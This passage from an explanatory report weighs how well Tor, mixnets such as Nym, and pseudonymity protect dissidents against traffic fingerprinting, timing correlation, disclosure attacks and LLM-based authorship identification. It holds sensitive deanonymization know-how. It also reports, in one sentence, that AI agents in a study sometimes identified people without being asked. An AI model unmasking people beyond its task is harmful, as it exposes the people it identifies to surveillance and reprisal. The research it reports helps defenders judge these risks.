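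The 2026 result seems to show that someone who knows exactly which pages to look for can pick out clean visits to them from real Tor traffic. It doesn't show that anyone can identify a website when the user might be on any of its pages. A group whose members all open the same fixed page, such as a guide for protesters, is more exposed than one that meets in the comments of a huge forum. Shadbeh and colleagues point out that many of the most sensitive pages are static and so suit the attack.

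*Stop, Don't Click Here Anymore*, presented at a security conference in 2024, notes that people often open several pages of one site in a row, which earlier attacks did not account for. These visits give an observer more data than a single visit would. The paper's summary still calls the real-world feasibility of fingerprinting "highly debated".

### When the target is rarer

The 2026 precision figure assumes ten harmless visits for every visit to a target page, a base rate of about 9%. That rate is reasonable for someone who is already a police suspect and reads the banned newspaper every day, but much too high for Tor users in general.

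Shadbeh and colleagues also report a version of the attack that catches 90% of target visits and wrongly flags about 0.2% of the others. When there are a hundred harmless visits for every target visit, its precision is about 80%. The other rows of this table apply the same error rates to different mixtures of traffic.

| Harmless visits for each target visit | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|
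| 10 | about 96% |
| 100 | about 80% |
| 1,000 | about 31% |
| 10,000 | about 4% |

The researchers' own relay handled about 1.3 million user connections a day before Tor introduced traffic splitting, and roughly 1% of them, or 13,000, yielded usable traces. At a false-positive rate of 0.2%, the software would raise about 26 false alarms a day at this one relay. If one reader a day opened a target page, only about one alarm in 30 would be real.

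An attacker can reduce false positives by making the software more cautious. When Shadbeh and colleagues cut the false-positive rate to about 0.05%, the software still recognised most target pages in at least three visits out of four. At 75% recall, precision would be about 60% with a thousand harmless visits per target visit, and 13% with ten thousand. Some police forces would find this improvement useful even if only one name in eight on the resulting list was right, but it still falls well short of letting an attacker read everybody's traffic.

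The Tor Project's prediction that false alarms would overwhelm the attack thus holds for searches of the whole network but not for short lists of suspects. The 2026 test contradicted a separate belief that real background traffic alone would confuse the software. In the test that pooled visits from both countries, the best attack did at least as well against real background traffic as against laboratory traffic.

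### Padding and its price

Relays and browsers can disguise traffic patterns by adding dummy packets, delaying real ones, or sending them along several routes. Cui and colleagues find that, throughout this research, better protection requires more bandwidth, more delay or both. They explain that timing is especially hard to disguise because it depends on the user, the network and the website's server.

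FRONT, one of the best-known padding schemes, scatters dummy packets mostly over the start of a page load, where the traffic pattern reveals the most. This adds data but doesn't delay real packets. Xu and colleagues tested FRONT against a neural network small enough to train on an ordinary processor. In a closed world of 95 sites, where random guessing would be right about 1% of the time, the network identified 94.1% of undefended visits and 54.2% of visits protected by FRONT.

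Padding therefore greatly reduced the attacker's accuracy but left much of it intact. When Xu and colleagues shuffled the order of the packets and retrained the network, its accuracy fell to 7.6%, so it had relied mostly on packet order, which the dummy packets had disturbed but not erased. The network didn't use timing at all, and a larger one that did might do better. However, 54% accuracy in a closed world would mean far less on the open web, where thousands of unrelated padded pages could resemble a target.

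WTF-PAD, an earlier defense, fills suspicious gaps in the traffic with dummy packets, but the Deep Fingerprinting attack largely defeated it in 2018. *Rate-Distortion Function for Encrypted Traffic Side-Channel Defense* (2026) compares these defenses with the best theoretically attainable trade-off between leakage and disturbance to the traffic. In a small sample, considering only the gaps between packets, FRONT and WTF-PAD came close to that limit, while TrafficSliver, which splits traffic among several guards, was further away. If this holds more widely, cleverer padding of the same kind can add little protection, and users who want more will have to accept higher bandwidth use or longer delays, an approach that mixnets take furthest.

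All these results come from the laboratory. Cherubin and colleagues could not test padding on real users because a defence has to be running in Tor before anyone can measure its effect there.

### Splitting traffic between two guards

Tor has, however, introduced one change that affects fingerprinting. Conflux, which was designed to relieve congestion, splits a connection between two routes that start at different guards and meet at the same exit, so only part of the page's traffic passes through each guard. In the 2026 test, this cut Deep Fingerprinting's F1 score from 0.939 to 0.379.

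The protection depends on how evenly Conflux divides the traffic. It sends more data over whichever route responds faster, so a guard with a quick connection to the user receives more of the page, usually including its revealing first part. Shadbeh and colleagues simulated this by slowing the competing guards by 128 milliseconds. The favoured guard received a median of 76% of each page, compared with 42% for an ordinary guard. At a false-positive rate of 0.5%, the best attack's recall rose from 0.522 to 0.881.

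With a hundred harmless visits per target visit, those figures give a precision of about 51% for the ordinary guard and 64% for the fast one. The share of readers who escape detection changes more, falling from nearly half to about one in eight. The fast guard's advantage was artificial, and the experiment doesn't show how many real guards have one. A guard in the user's own city would plausibly have one if the user's other guard were on another continent.

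Conflux adds little burden for the user and often makes browsing faster, but it reveals the user's address to two guard operators instead of one. It also doesn't protect against the internet provider, which carries both halves of the traffic. That is a serious gap for a dissident whose main worry is the state telephone company. After Shadbeh and colleagues removed abusive traffic, about 74% of the remaining connections at their guard didn't use Conflux, partly because of older software and partly because Conflux doesn't cover sites hosted inside Tor.

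### What the German police achieved

In September 2024, the German television programmes Panorama and STRG_F reported that police had used timing analysis to identify Tor users. The case concerned Boystown, a platform for images of child abuse. SecurityWeek's *Tor Responds to Reports of German Police Deanonymizing Users* attributes the operation to the Federal Criminal Police Office and prosecutors in Frankfurt.

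The police could already message a suspected operator of the platform on Ricochet, a chat program that worked through Tor. According to heise online's *Boystown investigations*, they watched many relays for traffic that moved at the same moment as their messages to him, and eventually identified his guard. A court then ordered Telefónica, an internet provider, to report which customers were connecting to that guard.

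The police were writing to the suspect themselves, so they already had the traffic from one of the two ends that flow correlation compares. An informer who chats with a member of a dissident group is in the same position.

heise online stresses that the provider's answer was probably a short list and was no proof that anyone on it ran Boystown. Ordinary police work had to do the rest. None of these accounts mentions machine learning. The police relied on patience, a large number of monitored relays and a cooperative phone company, and better software might have saved them time without replacing any of these.

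The number of people they identified is disputed. Matthias Marx of the Chaos Computer Club, a German hacker association, reviewed some of the documents. His post *Law enforcement undermines Tor* (2024), on marx.wtf, lists four successful identifications in one investigation, two involving Ricochet and two involving ordinary onion services, which are sites hosted inside Tor. He says the vulnerability existed from at least 2019 through 2021.

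Writing for the Tor Project, isabela and pavel (2024) replied in *Is Tor still safe to use?* that they believed the police had fully identified one user, who was running a long-retired version of Ricochet. That version lacked Vanguards, a protection that makes it harder to discover a user's guard and that Ricochet's successor has included since June 2022. They added that people who only browse are less exposed because their connections don't last as long. In October they also addressed the claim about ordinary onion services, writing that the affected service had probably lacked Vanguards too, though they could not confirm it.

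The journalists showed the documents to Marx's association but not to the Tor Project's staff. The Tor Project's explanation is plausible, but it rests on guesses about the victims' software. Marx, who saw more of the evidence, wondered whether to keep recommending onion services to journalists and whistleblowers before he knew whether Iran or China could use the same method. He also relayed a journalist's warning that the method works best when there is little traffic, as on a whistleblowing platform before a source sends something.

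For a dissident, the case is better evidence than any accuracy figure because police found actual people. It is also narrower evidence, because they pursued a few chosen targets in a country where they could compel the provider to help, and the work took time, according to marx.wtf. An authoritarian government could get the provider's help at least as easily, but it would have more trouble with relays abroad unless it set up its own.

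### Results that would change minds

The sceptics' case would weaken if someone repeated the 2026 test with real people's visits as the targets, labelled page by page, and recall stayed near 90%. Shadbeh and colleagues name this as the next step. It is hard to do ethically because the researchers would need to know what people were reading, but paid volunteers who agreed to share their browsing could supply the data. For mass surveillance to be credible, the false-positive rate would also have to be no more than a few in 100,000. If there were ten thousand harmless visits for each target visit, a rate of 0.005% and a recall of 90% would make nearly two in three alarms correct.

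The attacks would be less alarming if recall on those volunteers fell towards 2022 levels, or if software trained on one set of connections kept failing on others. Researchers are trying to fix that failure. *SCSM* (2026), for example, proposes a foundation model for fingerprinting, a large general-purpose model meant to work under new conditions. A padding scheme that ran on the live network and still worked after attackers retrained against it would help defenders more than another laboratory score.

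To test correlation properly, researchers would need to try it on thousands of simultaneous real connections and count the wrong matches. Documents alone could settle the German dispute. If they showed that the police had identified someone whose software included Vanguards, the Tor Project's main reassurance would no longer hold. We could infer much less from the case about people who use Tor today if all four targets lacked it.

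## Do mixnets protect people who keep talking to each other?

Anna writes to Boris most evenings. If she used Tor, it would forward her messages at once, so someone watching both their connections could match the timing. A mixnet delays and reorders messages to prevent this, and it can protect a single message well. But people who organise together exchange hundreds of messages with the same few contacts, and an observer can combine the small clues each message leaves.

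### From Anna's phone to Boris's

Loopix puts its equal-sized messages in Sphinx packets, which are encrypted in layers. Each layer contains the next address and how long the server should hold the packet. Removing a layer changes how the whole packet looks, so an observer can't recognise it when it leaves the server.

Piotrowska and colleagues arrange the mixes in layers, and each packet passes through one mix in each layer. They consider three or more layers a good choice. Anna's software picks a new route for every packet, even when they all go to Boris, so no single mix carries the whole conversation the way a Tor relay would.

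Some of the dummy packets loop through the network back to their sender. The mixes send such loops too, partly to detect attacks. An attacker could try to isolate Anna's message by blocking everyone else's at the entrance to a mix and seeing what comes out. The mix would then detect that its own loops had stopped returning, and it could send more dummies or shut down. The attacker can't let only the loops through, because they look like all the other packets.

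Nym, a commercial network based on Loopix, adds a gateway at each end of the route. According to *Hidden Services Protocol for Mixnets* (Constantinides, Rahimi and Nonis, 2026), each user keeps the same entry gateway for a long time. That gateway can identify its users, so anyone who learns which one Anna uses has a reason to target it. Her software sends a packet about every 20 milliseconds, whether or not she has written anything, and an extra dummy packet about every 200 milliseconds. According to Nym, each mix now holds a packet for 15 milliseconds on average by default. The paper still gives the average as 50 milliseconds, which was also the setting in the main experiments on Nym.

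How much a single honest mix on the route protects Anna depends on how well it shuffles messages, though mixnet designers usually promise that one is enough to keep her safe.

### Threshold, pool and Poisson mixes

A threshold mix waits until it has collected a fixed number of messages, say ten, then sends them all in random order. An observer then has one chance in ten of picking Anna's. But her message can't leave until the batch is full, which might take a second at noon and an hour at four in the morning. If the mix sends on a timer instead, the wait is predictable, but Anna's message may be the only one in the batch.

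A pool mix keeps some messages back each round. Suppose ten messages arrive each round and join ten already held, and the mix then sends out ten of the twenty at random. A message that leaves has a 50% chance of having arrived in this round, 25% of having arrived in the round before, and so on. The observer therefore has to consider many rounds, but a few messages are delayed for a long time. Mixmaster and Mixminion, two early mixnets for email, used pools. *Are we collaborative yet?* (Davitt, Ristea and Murdoch, 2026) cites measurements from 2006 that put Mixmaster's median delay at 2.7 hours.

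The Poisson mix, which Loopix and Nym use, has no rounds. It holds each packet for its own random time, so Anna doesn't have to wait for other people's packets to arrive. On average, it contains as many packets as arrive during one average delay. If 100 packets arrive per second and the mix holds each for an average of 50 milliseconds, it contains about five at any moment. At 15 milliseconds, it contains one or two. A message that arrives when traffic is light is mixed with few others, whereas a pool mix always holds some messages to mix it with.

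All the packets inside a Poisson mix are equally likely to leave next, but some senders are still more likely than others to have sent the packet that leaves, because earlier packets may already have gone. Suppose ten packets enter a mix and six leave. Four more then enter, and one packet leaves. There were eight inside, so each of the four later packets has a 12.5% chance of being the one that left. Each of the original ten had only a 40% chance of still being inside, so its chance is 5%. In Piotrowska and colleagues' notation, if n packets enter, k of them remain, and l more arrive, the next packet to leave is a given early one with probability k/(n(k + l)) and a given late one with probability 1/(k + l).

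The difference between 5% and 12.5% for a single message won't convict anyone, but the odds multiply if Anna is slightly more likely than Clara to have sent each of a hundred messages to the same person. *Mixnets on a tightrope* addresses this kind of bias. Counting only cases where the observer can rule somebody out may understate the observer's advantage by a factor of ten.

### How repeated contact gives people away

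Kesdogan and colleagues showed in 2002 that an observer can find a person's contacts without tracing any message through a mix. They called this a disclosure attack. Its simplest form needs only a record of who sent and who received messages in each batch.

Imagine a mixnet with 1,000 users besides Anna and no cover traffic, in which she writes to Boris once every evening. In any one batch, each of the other users has one chance in five of receiving something from somebody. The mixing itself is perfect. Anna would want to know how many people besides Boris could still be the person she writes to:

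| Evenings observed | Other people who could still be Anna's contact |
|---|---|
| 0 | 999 |
| 1 | about 200 |
| 2 | about 40 |
| 3 | about 8 |
| 4 | one or two |
| 5 | most likely nobody |

Boris is exposed because he is the only person who receives a message every time Anna sends one. A bigger crowd helps less than Anna might hope. Even with a million users, he would be the only one who still fit that pattern after nine or ten evenings.

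Real people have several contacts and don't write to all of them every day. The observer described by Kesdogan and colleagues therefore looked for a small set of people who could together account for all of Anna's messages, but this search becomes very slow as the numbers grow. Danezis's 2003 statistical disclosure attack replaced the search with averages, comparing how often each person receives something when Anna has sent a message and when she hasn't.

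Suppose Boris receives something in 30% of the batches Anna contributes to and in 20% of the others. After 100 batches of each kind, about 38 of the 999 other users would show a gap at least as large by chance, so Boris is still fairly well hidden. After 400 of each, probably none would. This calculation doesn't require machine learning, and a computer from 2003 could do it.

Loopix's dummy messages remove most of what these attacks rely on, but only while Anna's and Boris's software is running. If they both switch it on for half an hour every Thursday, the observer can compare when people are online instead of when they receive messages. Piotrowska and colleagues left statistical disclosure attacks for future work. Nym's technical documentation page *Mixnet · rotating exits* still lists such attacks over long sessions as a risk.

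Some designers estimate how long their system's protection will last. Davitt and colleagues describe Karaoke, a messaging system with delays of about seven seconds, whose mathematical guarantee against deanonymization lasts an estimated one year.

### Training a model on mix traffic

Mixing makes it hard to calculate how much privacy a person loses over a long conversation, so Mavroudis and Elahi estimated the loss with a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots. They trained the transformer on simulated traffic through one mix to tell which of two people was the persistent sender.

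The better such a model does after many messages, the more information the traffic must be leaking. But a poor result doesn't show that the traffic leaks little, because the model may have missed clues that a better one would find.

The estimate also depends on a simplified setting. It assumes a single mix, whereas a packet in Nym passes through three, although a single mix is a fair model for a route on which the other two are hostile. The observer had to choose between only two people, whereas the police might start with thousands. But the observer only watched, and a real attacker could also block or delay packets.

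Entropy, a common way of scoring a mixnet's anonymity, can miss this gradual loss. It measures how uncertain the observer is about who sent one message, and that uncertainty can stay high while evidence from many messages accumulates. Davitt and colleagues criticise the study behind Nym's delay settings for using entropy as its only measure of anonymity.

### Matching real connections through Nym

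*MixMatch* (Oldenburg, Juarez and colleagues, 2024) tested an attacker who runs the gateways of two Nym users and wants to know whether those users are exchanging a file. One of the researchers, Claudia Diaz, also worked for Nym, so the company had little reason to welcome a strong result. The researchers first ran the test on an isolated copy of the network on one machine, with no lost packets and almost no travel time, and then repeated it on the live network.

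They compared a neural network with a conventional statistical test, which checks whether packets come out after the delays that the mixes should produce. With 100 packets to examine and a false-positive rate of 1%, the two methods found these shares of the real pairs:

| | Neural network | Statistical test |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated copy of Nym | about 60% | about 47% |
| Live network | about 26% | about 28% |

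The attack did much worse on the live network because packets got lost and their travel times varied. That protection was accidental, and Oldenburg and colleagues think an attacker could adapt to it. Suppose 100 people at one hostile gateway are each exchanging files with one of 100 people at another. Of the 10,000 possible pairs, 100 are real. At a 26% detection rate, the neural network would find 26 of them and wrongly flag 99 others, so about 21% of the pairs it flagged would be real.

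Machine learning did surprisingly little better than traditional statistics, because the researchers understood how the mixes delay packets and built this into the statistical test. They also adapted a leading neural attack on Tor, but it found only 3% of the pairs on the live network. Attacks that work against Tor evidently need substantial rethinking to work against mixnets.

In the isolated copy, looping cover traffic and longer delays both hindered the attack. Without the cover traffic, the attack found as many real pairs while making about 10,000 times fewer false accusations. Shortening the average delay per mix from 50 to 20 milliseconds let it find practically all the pairs, while lengthening the delay to 200 milliseconds cut its success to about 13%. Nym's current default is 15 milliseconds, even shorter than the 20 at which the attack found nearly everyone, although real internet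 conditions should help users somewhat.

More data also helped the attacker. After 500 packets, a few seconds later, both methods found about 98% of the pairs in the isolated copy, with one false match per 100,000. But the two users communicated with nobody else, and the attacker knew when each download began and ended. The attack is almost useless against very short exchanges, so sending a video is riskier than sending a line of text.

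A year later, the same team got nearly perfect results on the live network. In *Shift Your Shape*, Oldenburg, Juarez and colleagues (2025) studied people who use Nym to reach the ordinary internet, with an attacker who controlled both the entry and exit gateways. The packet rate depended on how much data the user was transferring, so the same busy and quiet periods appeared at both gateways. After one minute, their neural network scored 0.9998 on a measure that combines precision and recall, where 1 is perfect, even though only about one in 5,300 candidate pairs was a real match.

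This is the strongest evidence against the mixnets people can use today, because the traffic came from the live network and the base rate was low. Software that kept strictly to Loopix's fixed average rate would not show such a pattern, so the result is stronger evidence against the way Nym carries web traffic than against the underlying design. Neither study examined short messages exchanged over several weeks, which is how a group like the newspaper's would mostly use the network.

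Oldenburg and colleagues found that the right combination of defences could offer meaningful protection. One user on Nym's forum, in the thread *Traffic confirmation against Nym*, took the study to show that longer delays alone help little, while splitting traffic among several gateways and injecting extra packets helps more. Nym has since given users control over the delay, the sending rate and the amount of cover traffic. This helps people who understand the settings, but someone who turns them down for speed loses some protection and may not realise how much.

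### When some of the mixes are hostile

The promise about one honest mix holds for each packet separately. *When Mixnets Fail* (Rahimi, 2026) calculates what happens when people send many packets. If an attacker controls a tenth of the mixes in each of three layers, a packet has one chance in a thousand (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1) of meeting only hostile mixes. Anna's software picks a new route for every packet, so each one independently carries the same risk, and the chance that at least one of m packets meets only hostile mixes is 1 − 0.999^m.

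If each of Anna's messages fits in one packet and brings one packet in reply, 100 messages give the attacker an 18% chance of catching at least one packet, and 1,000 messages give an 86% chance. Sending files raises the risk much faster. Rahimi estimates that exposure becomes almost certain after about 4 megabytes if the attacker controls this share of the mixes, after 1 megabyte if it controls a fifth, and after 30 megabytes if it controls a twentieth. Anna's dummy packets don't reduce this risk.

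In Nym, a caught packet doesn't immediately reveal Anna's name to the attacker, because the first mix receives the packet from her gateway. But it narrows the search to that gateway's users, and the attacker can then pressure the gateway's operator.

An adversary could plausibly control a tenth of the mixes. Rahimi found that more than 20% of Nym's mixes were in the United States, 19% in Finland and 15% in Germany, and any of these governments could try to compel the operators in its country to cooperate. The police in an authoritarian country would have more trouble with operators abroad and might have to set up their own mixes. Cao and Green (2026), in *Analysis and Attacks on the Reputation System of Nym*, estimated that controlling a fifth of the network's active relays would take deposits of about $1.7 million. They also found a flaw in how Nym rates its relays that cut this cost to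 less than $18,000. They reported it to Nym, which stopped work on its existing rating systems and began building a replacement.

Rahimi proposes using fewer routes for each conversation, which would reduce exposure to hostile mixes by up to 80%. This would also slightly help an observer of the whole network, because each conversation's traffic would be less spread out. Tor users already accept a similar tradeoff when their software keeps the same first relay for months.

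### Strong anonymity, short delays, little traffic

Das and colleagues proved in 2018 that no system can combine strong anonymity, low delay and low bandwidth use, a result known as the anonymity trilemma. Strong anonymity here means that an observer of the whole network learns practically nothing from watching. To hide who sent a message, everyone who might have sent it must also send something while it is on its way. If messages take ten seconds to arrive, each user has to send a packet roughly every ten seconds, and cutting the delay to one second requires ten times as many packets.

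Nym keeps delays short, which requires more traffic. With three mixes at 15 milliseconds each, a packet spends about 45 milliseconds being mixed, during which every other user sends two or three packets. This takes about 1 megabit per second, or 450 megabytes an hour, which comes to about 11 gigabytes a day for someone who never switches it off. Few people could afford this on a prepaid phone plan. A network for text messages that used a total delay of four seconds could achieve the same overlap between users with about 5 megabytes an hour.

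Satisfying the trilemma is necessary for strong anonymity but doesn't guarantee it. *SoK on Performance Bounds in Anonymous Communication* (2020) compares systems against several such limits and finds that Loopix, in one typical configuration, meets nearly all of them. The exception is that Loopix can't fully hide from an observer whether one person sent many messages or many people sent one each, because a single user's messages queue up and arrive more slowly.

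Tests of Loopix suggest that Nym's delays have become too short. In a simulation with 100 users, Piotrowska and colleagues found that anonymity was good if each user sent at least two packets during the average delay at one mix, and weak if each sent only one. Nym users send about 2.75 packets during a 50-millisecond delay but only 0.8 during a 15-millisecond delay. The simulated network was much smaller than Nym, so this comparison is only a rough warning.

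### How long people will wait

Davitt and colleagues tested how much delay people can work with. Each of their 288 participants filled in short quizzes with a simulated partner, whose typing reached them late, as it would through a mixnet. The researchers designed the task so that the two would repeatedly interfere with each other, which makes delay more annoying than it would be in most real applications.

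| Average delay | Average time to finish the quiz |
|---|---|
| 1 second | 78 seconds |
| 4 seconds | 82 seconds |
| 7 seconds | 88 seconds |
| 10 seconds | 96 seconds |
| No partner | 102 seconds |

At delays of one and four seconds, people clearly finished faster together than alone. At seven and ten seconds, the difference was small enough to be chance. Frustration rose with each increase in delay, but hardly anyone gave up, even at ten seconds, though participants were being paid a small amount.

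This is encouraging for groups that exchange text messages. Nym could make its delays more than twenty times longer and still keep them within a second, which people tolerated while typing in the same document. Davitt and colleagues recommend starting with delays between one and four seconds, and think Nym's present delays are probably too short to stop the most sophisticated attacks. Longer delays could also let phones send less often and save battery.

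People tolerate less delay when they browse the web, because loading a page takes many exchanges in a row. Nym (2026) admits that its mixnet is "simply too slow for everyday usage" and often slower than Tor. Some of that delay does not improve anonymity. When Constantinides and colleagues made the packets five times larger, pages hosted inside the network loaded about five times faster, which suggests that much of the delay came from splitting pages into small packets.

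Users who leave because of the delay also weaken the protection for those who stay. Davitt and colleagues cite an experiment on an earlier anonymity network in which the number of users fell steadily with each second of delay the operators added.

### How many people use one

Nym is the only mixnet that Rahimi counts as in practical use, and it is small. Nym put its user base in the thousands in early 2026 and hoped that partnerships with a browser and a cryptocurrency wallet would raise it to hundreds of thousands. Cao and Green found the total hard to measure but cite an estimate of 13,000 downloads for the Android app. Not all Nym users use the mixnet, since the app also has a faster mode that skips the mixes.

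Cao and Green report that Nym carries about 3 billion packets a day. A phone that ran the mixnet all day at the default rate would send nearly 5 million, so the total corresponds to only about 600 such phones, or fewer if the total includes each packet once per relay. This rough estimate also suggests that the number of people using Nym at any given moment is much smaller than the number of downloads.

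Anna may be hidden among even fewer people. Nym's *Mixnet via IPR* warns that when few users share an exit, their anonymity set shrinks. If she is the only person in her city on the network at three in the morning, the thousands of users elsewhere don't hide her from police who already know the sender is local.

### Being seen to use a mixnet

A mixnet hides whom Anna writes to, but not that she uses it. Nym's *Mixnet · single exit* states that the local network can see that someone is using the mixnet, but not the destination, the volume of real data or what the person is doing. The cover traffic that hides Anna's messages may make her easier to notice, since few other applications send equal-sized packets around the clock.

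Some governments block VPNs, so Nym has worked on disguising its traffic. In a review of its first year, Nym describes one disguise that makes its fast mode harder to recognise and another that hides the VPN tunnel inside an ordinary web protocol. It says the app now works in some of the most heavily censored countries. But it describes these disguises for the VPN, not the mixnet, and getting past an automatic filter is easier than going unnoticed by an investigator who examines one person's connection.

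The danger of being seen using a mixnet depends on who else uses it. Suppose all twenty members of the underground newspaper install one in a city where only thirty other people have it. The police can ask the internet providers for a list of users and get fifty names, 40% of them members, without analysing any messages. If 5,000 other residents use the mixnet for banking or gossip, the share falls to 0.4%, about the same as among the people flagged by the automated test that wrongly flagged 5,000 innocent people. The newspaper's safety would then depend largely on thousands of people who have nothing to hide and are willing to put up with a slower connection.

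## Can writing and posting history identify people behind pseudonyms?

The underground newspaper's columnist can send her articles through a mixnet, and the police may never find out where they came from. But the mixnet doesn't change the text, so police who read the newspaper could still identify her from the facts she mentions or the way she writes.

### Facts and habits

Suppose the columnist mentions over several years that she is a nurse, lives near the port and keeps bees. A city of a million people might have 10,000 nurses, of whom 500 live near the port, and only one of those 500 might keep bees. None of these facts is secret, and any one of them alone would leave her well hidden, but together they shrink her anonymity set to one person.

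Stylometry identifies an author from writing habits rather than subject matter. These habits include sentence length, punctuation and how often someone uses small words such as "the" and "of". Narayanan and colleagues tried it on 100,000 blogs in 2012. Zhang and Zhang (2026) explain in *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent* that such methods trained software on features researchers had chosen by hand, including word frequencies and sentence structure. The software could name only people whose writing samples it had.

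Language models learn the same skill without anyone intending to teach it. *Truesight*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, gives a plausible reason. A model learns by predicting the next word of a text, and one of the best clues to the next word is who is writing. An economist and a teenager will finish the same sentence differently, so a model that can tell them apart predicts better.

Facts and style are hard to separate. A nurse uses medical words because of her job, but they also become part of her style. *One-Shot Style Transfer LLM Log-Probabilities for Authorship Attribution and Verification* (Miralles-González, Huertas-Tato and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which several features that were supposed to be independent of topic varied with it.

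### Matching accounts by what people say

Lermen and colleagues say their attack ends practical obscurity for pseudonymous posters. It relies mainly on facts about the poster. They tested it on 338 users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, who had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles. After removing names, links and other direct identifiers, they gave an AI agent a description of each user and let it search the web. The agent named 226 people correctly and 25 wrongly, and declined to answer for nearly all the others, giving a recall of 67% at a precision of 90%. Each profile cost $1 to $4 to process, so each correct name cost about $1.50 to $6.

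In a larger test, they tried to match 987 LinkedIn profiles to the same people's accounts among about 89,000 Hacker News users. When set so that 99% of its matches were correct, their system found 45.1% of the people. An adapted version of the older method used on the Netflix ratings found 0.1%.

Part of this gap comes from using the older method on conversation instead of tables. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) compared AI agents with a classical method on the Netflix data itself. With the fewest clues, the agents identified 79.2% of people and the classical method 56.0%. AI therefore helps somewhat with tables and far more with ordinary prose, which is what dissidents publish. The agents also sometimes identified people without being asked to.

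Accounts become easier to link as people reveal more small details. Lermen and colleagues split each Reddit film fan's comments into two profiles and tried to match them using only the films discussed. At 90% precision, they matched 3.1% of the people who mentioned just one film in both profiles, and 48.1% of those who mentioned at least ten.

A government may have to search among many more people than these tests included. When Lermen and colleagues split users' Reddit histories by date, recall fell steadily as they increased the number of candidates to 10,000. If that trend continued to a million candidates, the attack would find about 35% of people at 90% precision. They call this a coarse extrapolation with large margins of error. The extrapolation assumes that the right person is always among the candidates, but a dissident may have no other account to find.

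They estimate that even if only one account in 10,000 had a match, the attack would find at least 9% of the people who could be matched, still at 90% precision. This is their least well-supported figure. To be that precise, the system could wrongly match only about one in a million of the accounts that have no match, but they tested it on only 5,000 such accounts. Even if it made no mistakes on those, its true error rate could be as high as one in 1,700, and fewer than 2% of its matches would then be right.

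Lermen and colleagues warn that their edited Hacker News profiles are "much easier to identify than most pseudonymous accounts". Their closest test of people who expected privacy used interviews that Anthropic had partly redacted and published. Of 33 scientists who had talked about their past research, the agent seems to have named nine correctly, and it named two others wrongly. However, a scientist who describes published work is much easier to trace than a nurse who complains about her hospital.

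### Recognition from 125 words

In April 2026, Kelsey Piper tested whether AI models could identify her from a short writing sample, without her posting history. She gave the newly released Claude Opus 4.7 the first 125 words of her unpublished column about a foreign television series, and she reported in The Argument that it named her as the most likely author. ChatGPT guessed Matt Yglesias and Gemini guessed Scott Alexander, both well-known bloggers.

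Piper points out that the subject narrowed the list of candidates, since few people write political columns. But Claude also recognised her in a pupil's progress report, a film review and a college application essay she had written 15 years earlier. It needed about 500 words of a fantasy novel to identify her. She got the same answer on a friend's computer, so Claude was probably not reading her account details. One reader suggested that it had learned to guess her name first, because she is known for asking chatbots to identify authors.

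Other writers had similar experiences. FlowingData's *Writing style as your digital fingerprint* (2026) quotes the columnist Megan McArdle, whom Claude recognised from 1,132 words of an unpublished science fiction novel and from a shorter passage of her mother's eulogy. The *‘truesight (stylometry)’ directory* on gwern.net lists more such reports. These accounts don't show how often such recognition succeeds, because people whom Claude failed to recognise had less reason to write about it.

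In *Claude doesn't know who you are*, a blogger whom Opus 4.7 had often identified reported that a later version, Opus 4.8, refused much more often and never guessed correctly. Commenters disagreed about whether Anthropic had trained it to withhold names or it had become worse at the task. Opus 4.8 did identify one commenter from 500 words. Another commenter remarked that an official who pressed a model for a name after it refused would have trouble checking the answer.

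### A systematic test

Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) showed in *Frontier models need only one text* that models could still identify authors from their writing. They gave the models one text at a time, with no web access, list of candidates or other writing samples, and asked who wrote it. Their largest collection contained 15,136 anonymous peer reviews from ICML 2020, a machine-learning conference.

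*Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review* (2026) criticises earlier studies for relying on obvious clues in the text and for not keeping test texts clearly separate from the models' training data. The ICML reviews avoid the second problem because ICML never published them or revealed who wrote them.

Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, named the right reviewer for 55% of them. Opus 5.5, released in September, did so for 49%. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the only model in this test that anyone can download and run, did so for 5%. A ministry that doesn't want a foreign company to see whom it is investigating would therefore have had to use a much weaker tool, though that gap may not last.

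Reviewers are unusually easy to identify because they publish long papers under their own names, often on the subjects they review, and there are only a few thousand of them. When Desai and colleagues gave Fable 5.2 the conference's public list of reviewers, it named the right one for 76% of a sample of 2,000 reviews, up from 55% without it. It could have identified at most 84%, because some reviewers had kept their names off the list. Police with a list of suspects would have the same kind of advantage.

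Pseudonymous Reddit comments are closer to what a dissident might write. Fable 5.2 gave the right username for 31% of 1,258 recent comments, compared with 17% for Opus 5.5. A correct answer links a new comment to an existing account, but an investigator would still have to find out who owns the account. Accuracy ranged from 79% in a forum about the programming language C++ to 13% in one about anthropology.

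The models also gave a confidence level for each answer. On recent public texts, Fable 5.2's confidence was at least 25% for a quarter of its answers, and 87% of those were right. Desai and colleagues conclude that its confident answers are almost always correct, but this depends on how many of the writers it can recognise. Suppose the police submit 1,000 unsigned articles, only 20 of them by people the model can recognise. If it performs as it did in the test, it will confidently attribute about 16 of those 20 to the right person and about 44 of the other articles to the wrong one, so only about 27% of its confident answers will be right.

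The police could instead act only on answers with at least 80% confidence. Of all Fable 5.2's answers, 0.3% were both wrong and that confident, which would mean about three false accusations in the same pile. But the police would also miss more of the real authors.

Much of this success seems to come from content. In a separate collection of published reviews, Fable 5.2 named 80% of the reviewers who had cited their own work and 17% of the others. Desai and colleagues also tested Opus 5.5 on 34 new research papers. Given only five keywords and asked to name two people who worked on that problem, it named one of the paper's authors 12% of the time. With the title and abstract, it did so 53% of the time. Given the full text and asked who wrote it, it was right for 76% of the papers. Knowing the topic was clearly not enough, but a full paper contains more facts and more of the author's style,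 so the test can't show how much each contributed.

The models' explanations don't settle this either. Most of the checkable claims in them were true, but the models may have made their guesses for other reasons.

### People with little public writing

Fable 5.2 recognised people mainly when its training data probably included a lot of their writing. It correctly attributed 69% of comments by Reddit users who had posted more than 500 times in the same forum over the previous year, 13% for those with one to 50 posts, and 2% for those who hadn't posted there at all. For short stories, it named every author whose books had more than 10,000 ratings on the book site Goodreads, but only 4% of authors who had no profile there.

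Desai and colleagues could predict much of this by asking a model to rate its familiarity with a name or username. In a test with five attempts per comment, Fable 5.2 was right all five times for 93% of comments by the users it rated most familiar, but for only 0.4% of comments by users it rated completely unfamiliar. A dissident who has never written publicly under her own name is therefore in a much better position than Piper, even if the police have several of her pamphlets.

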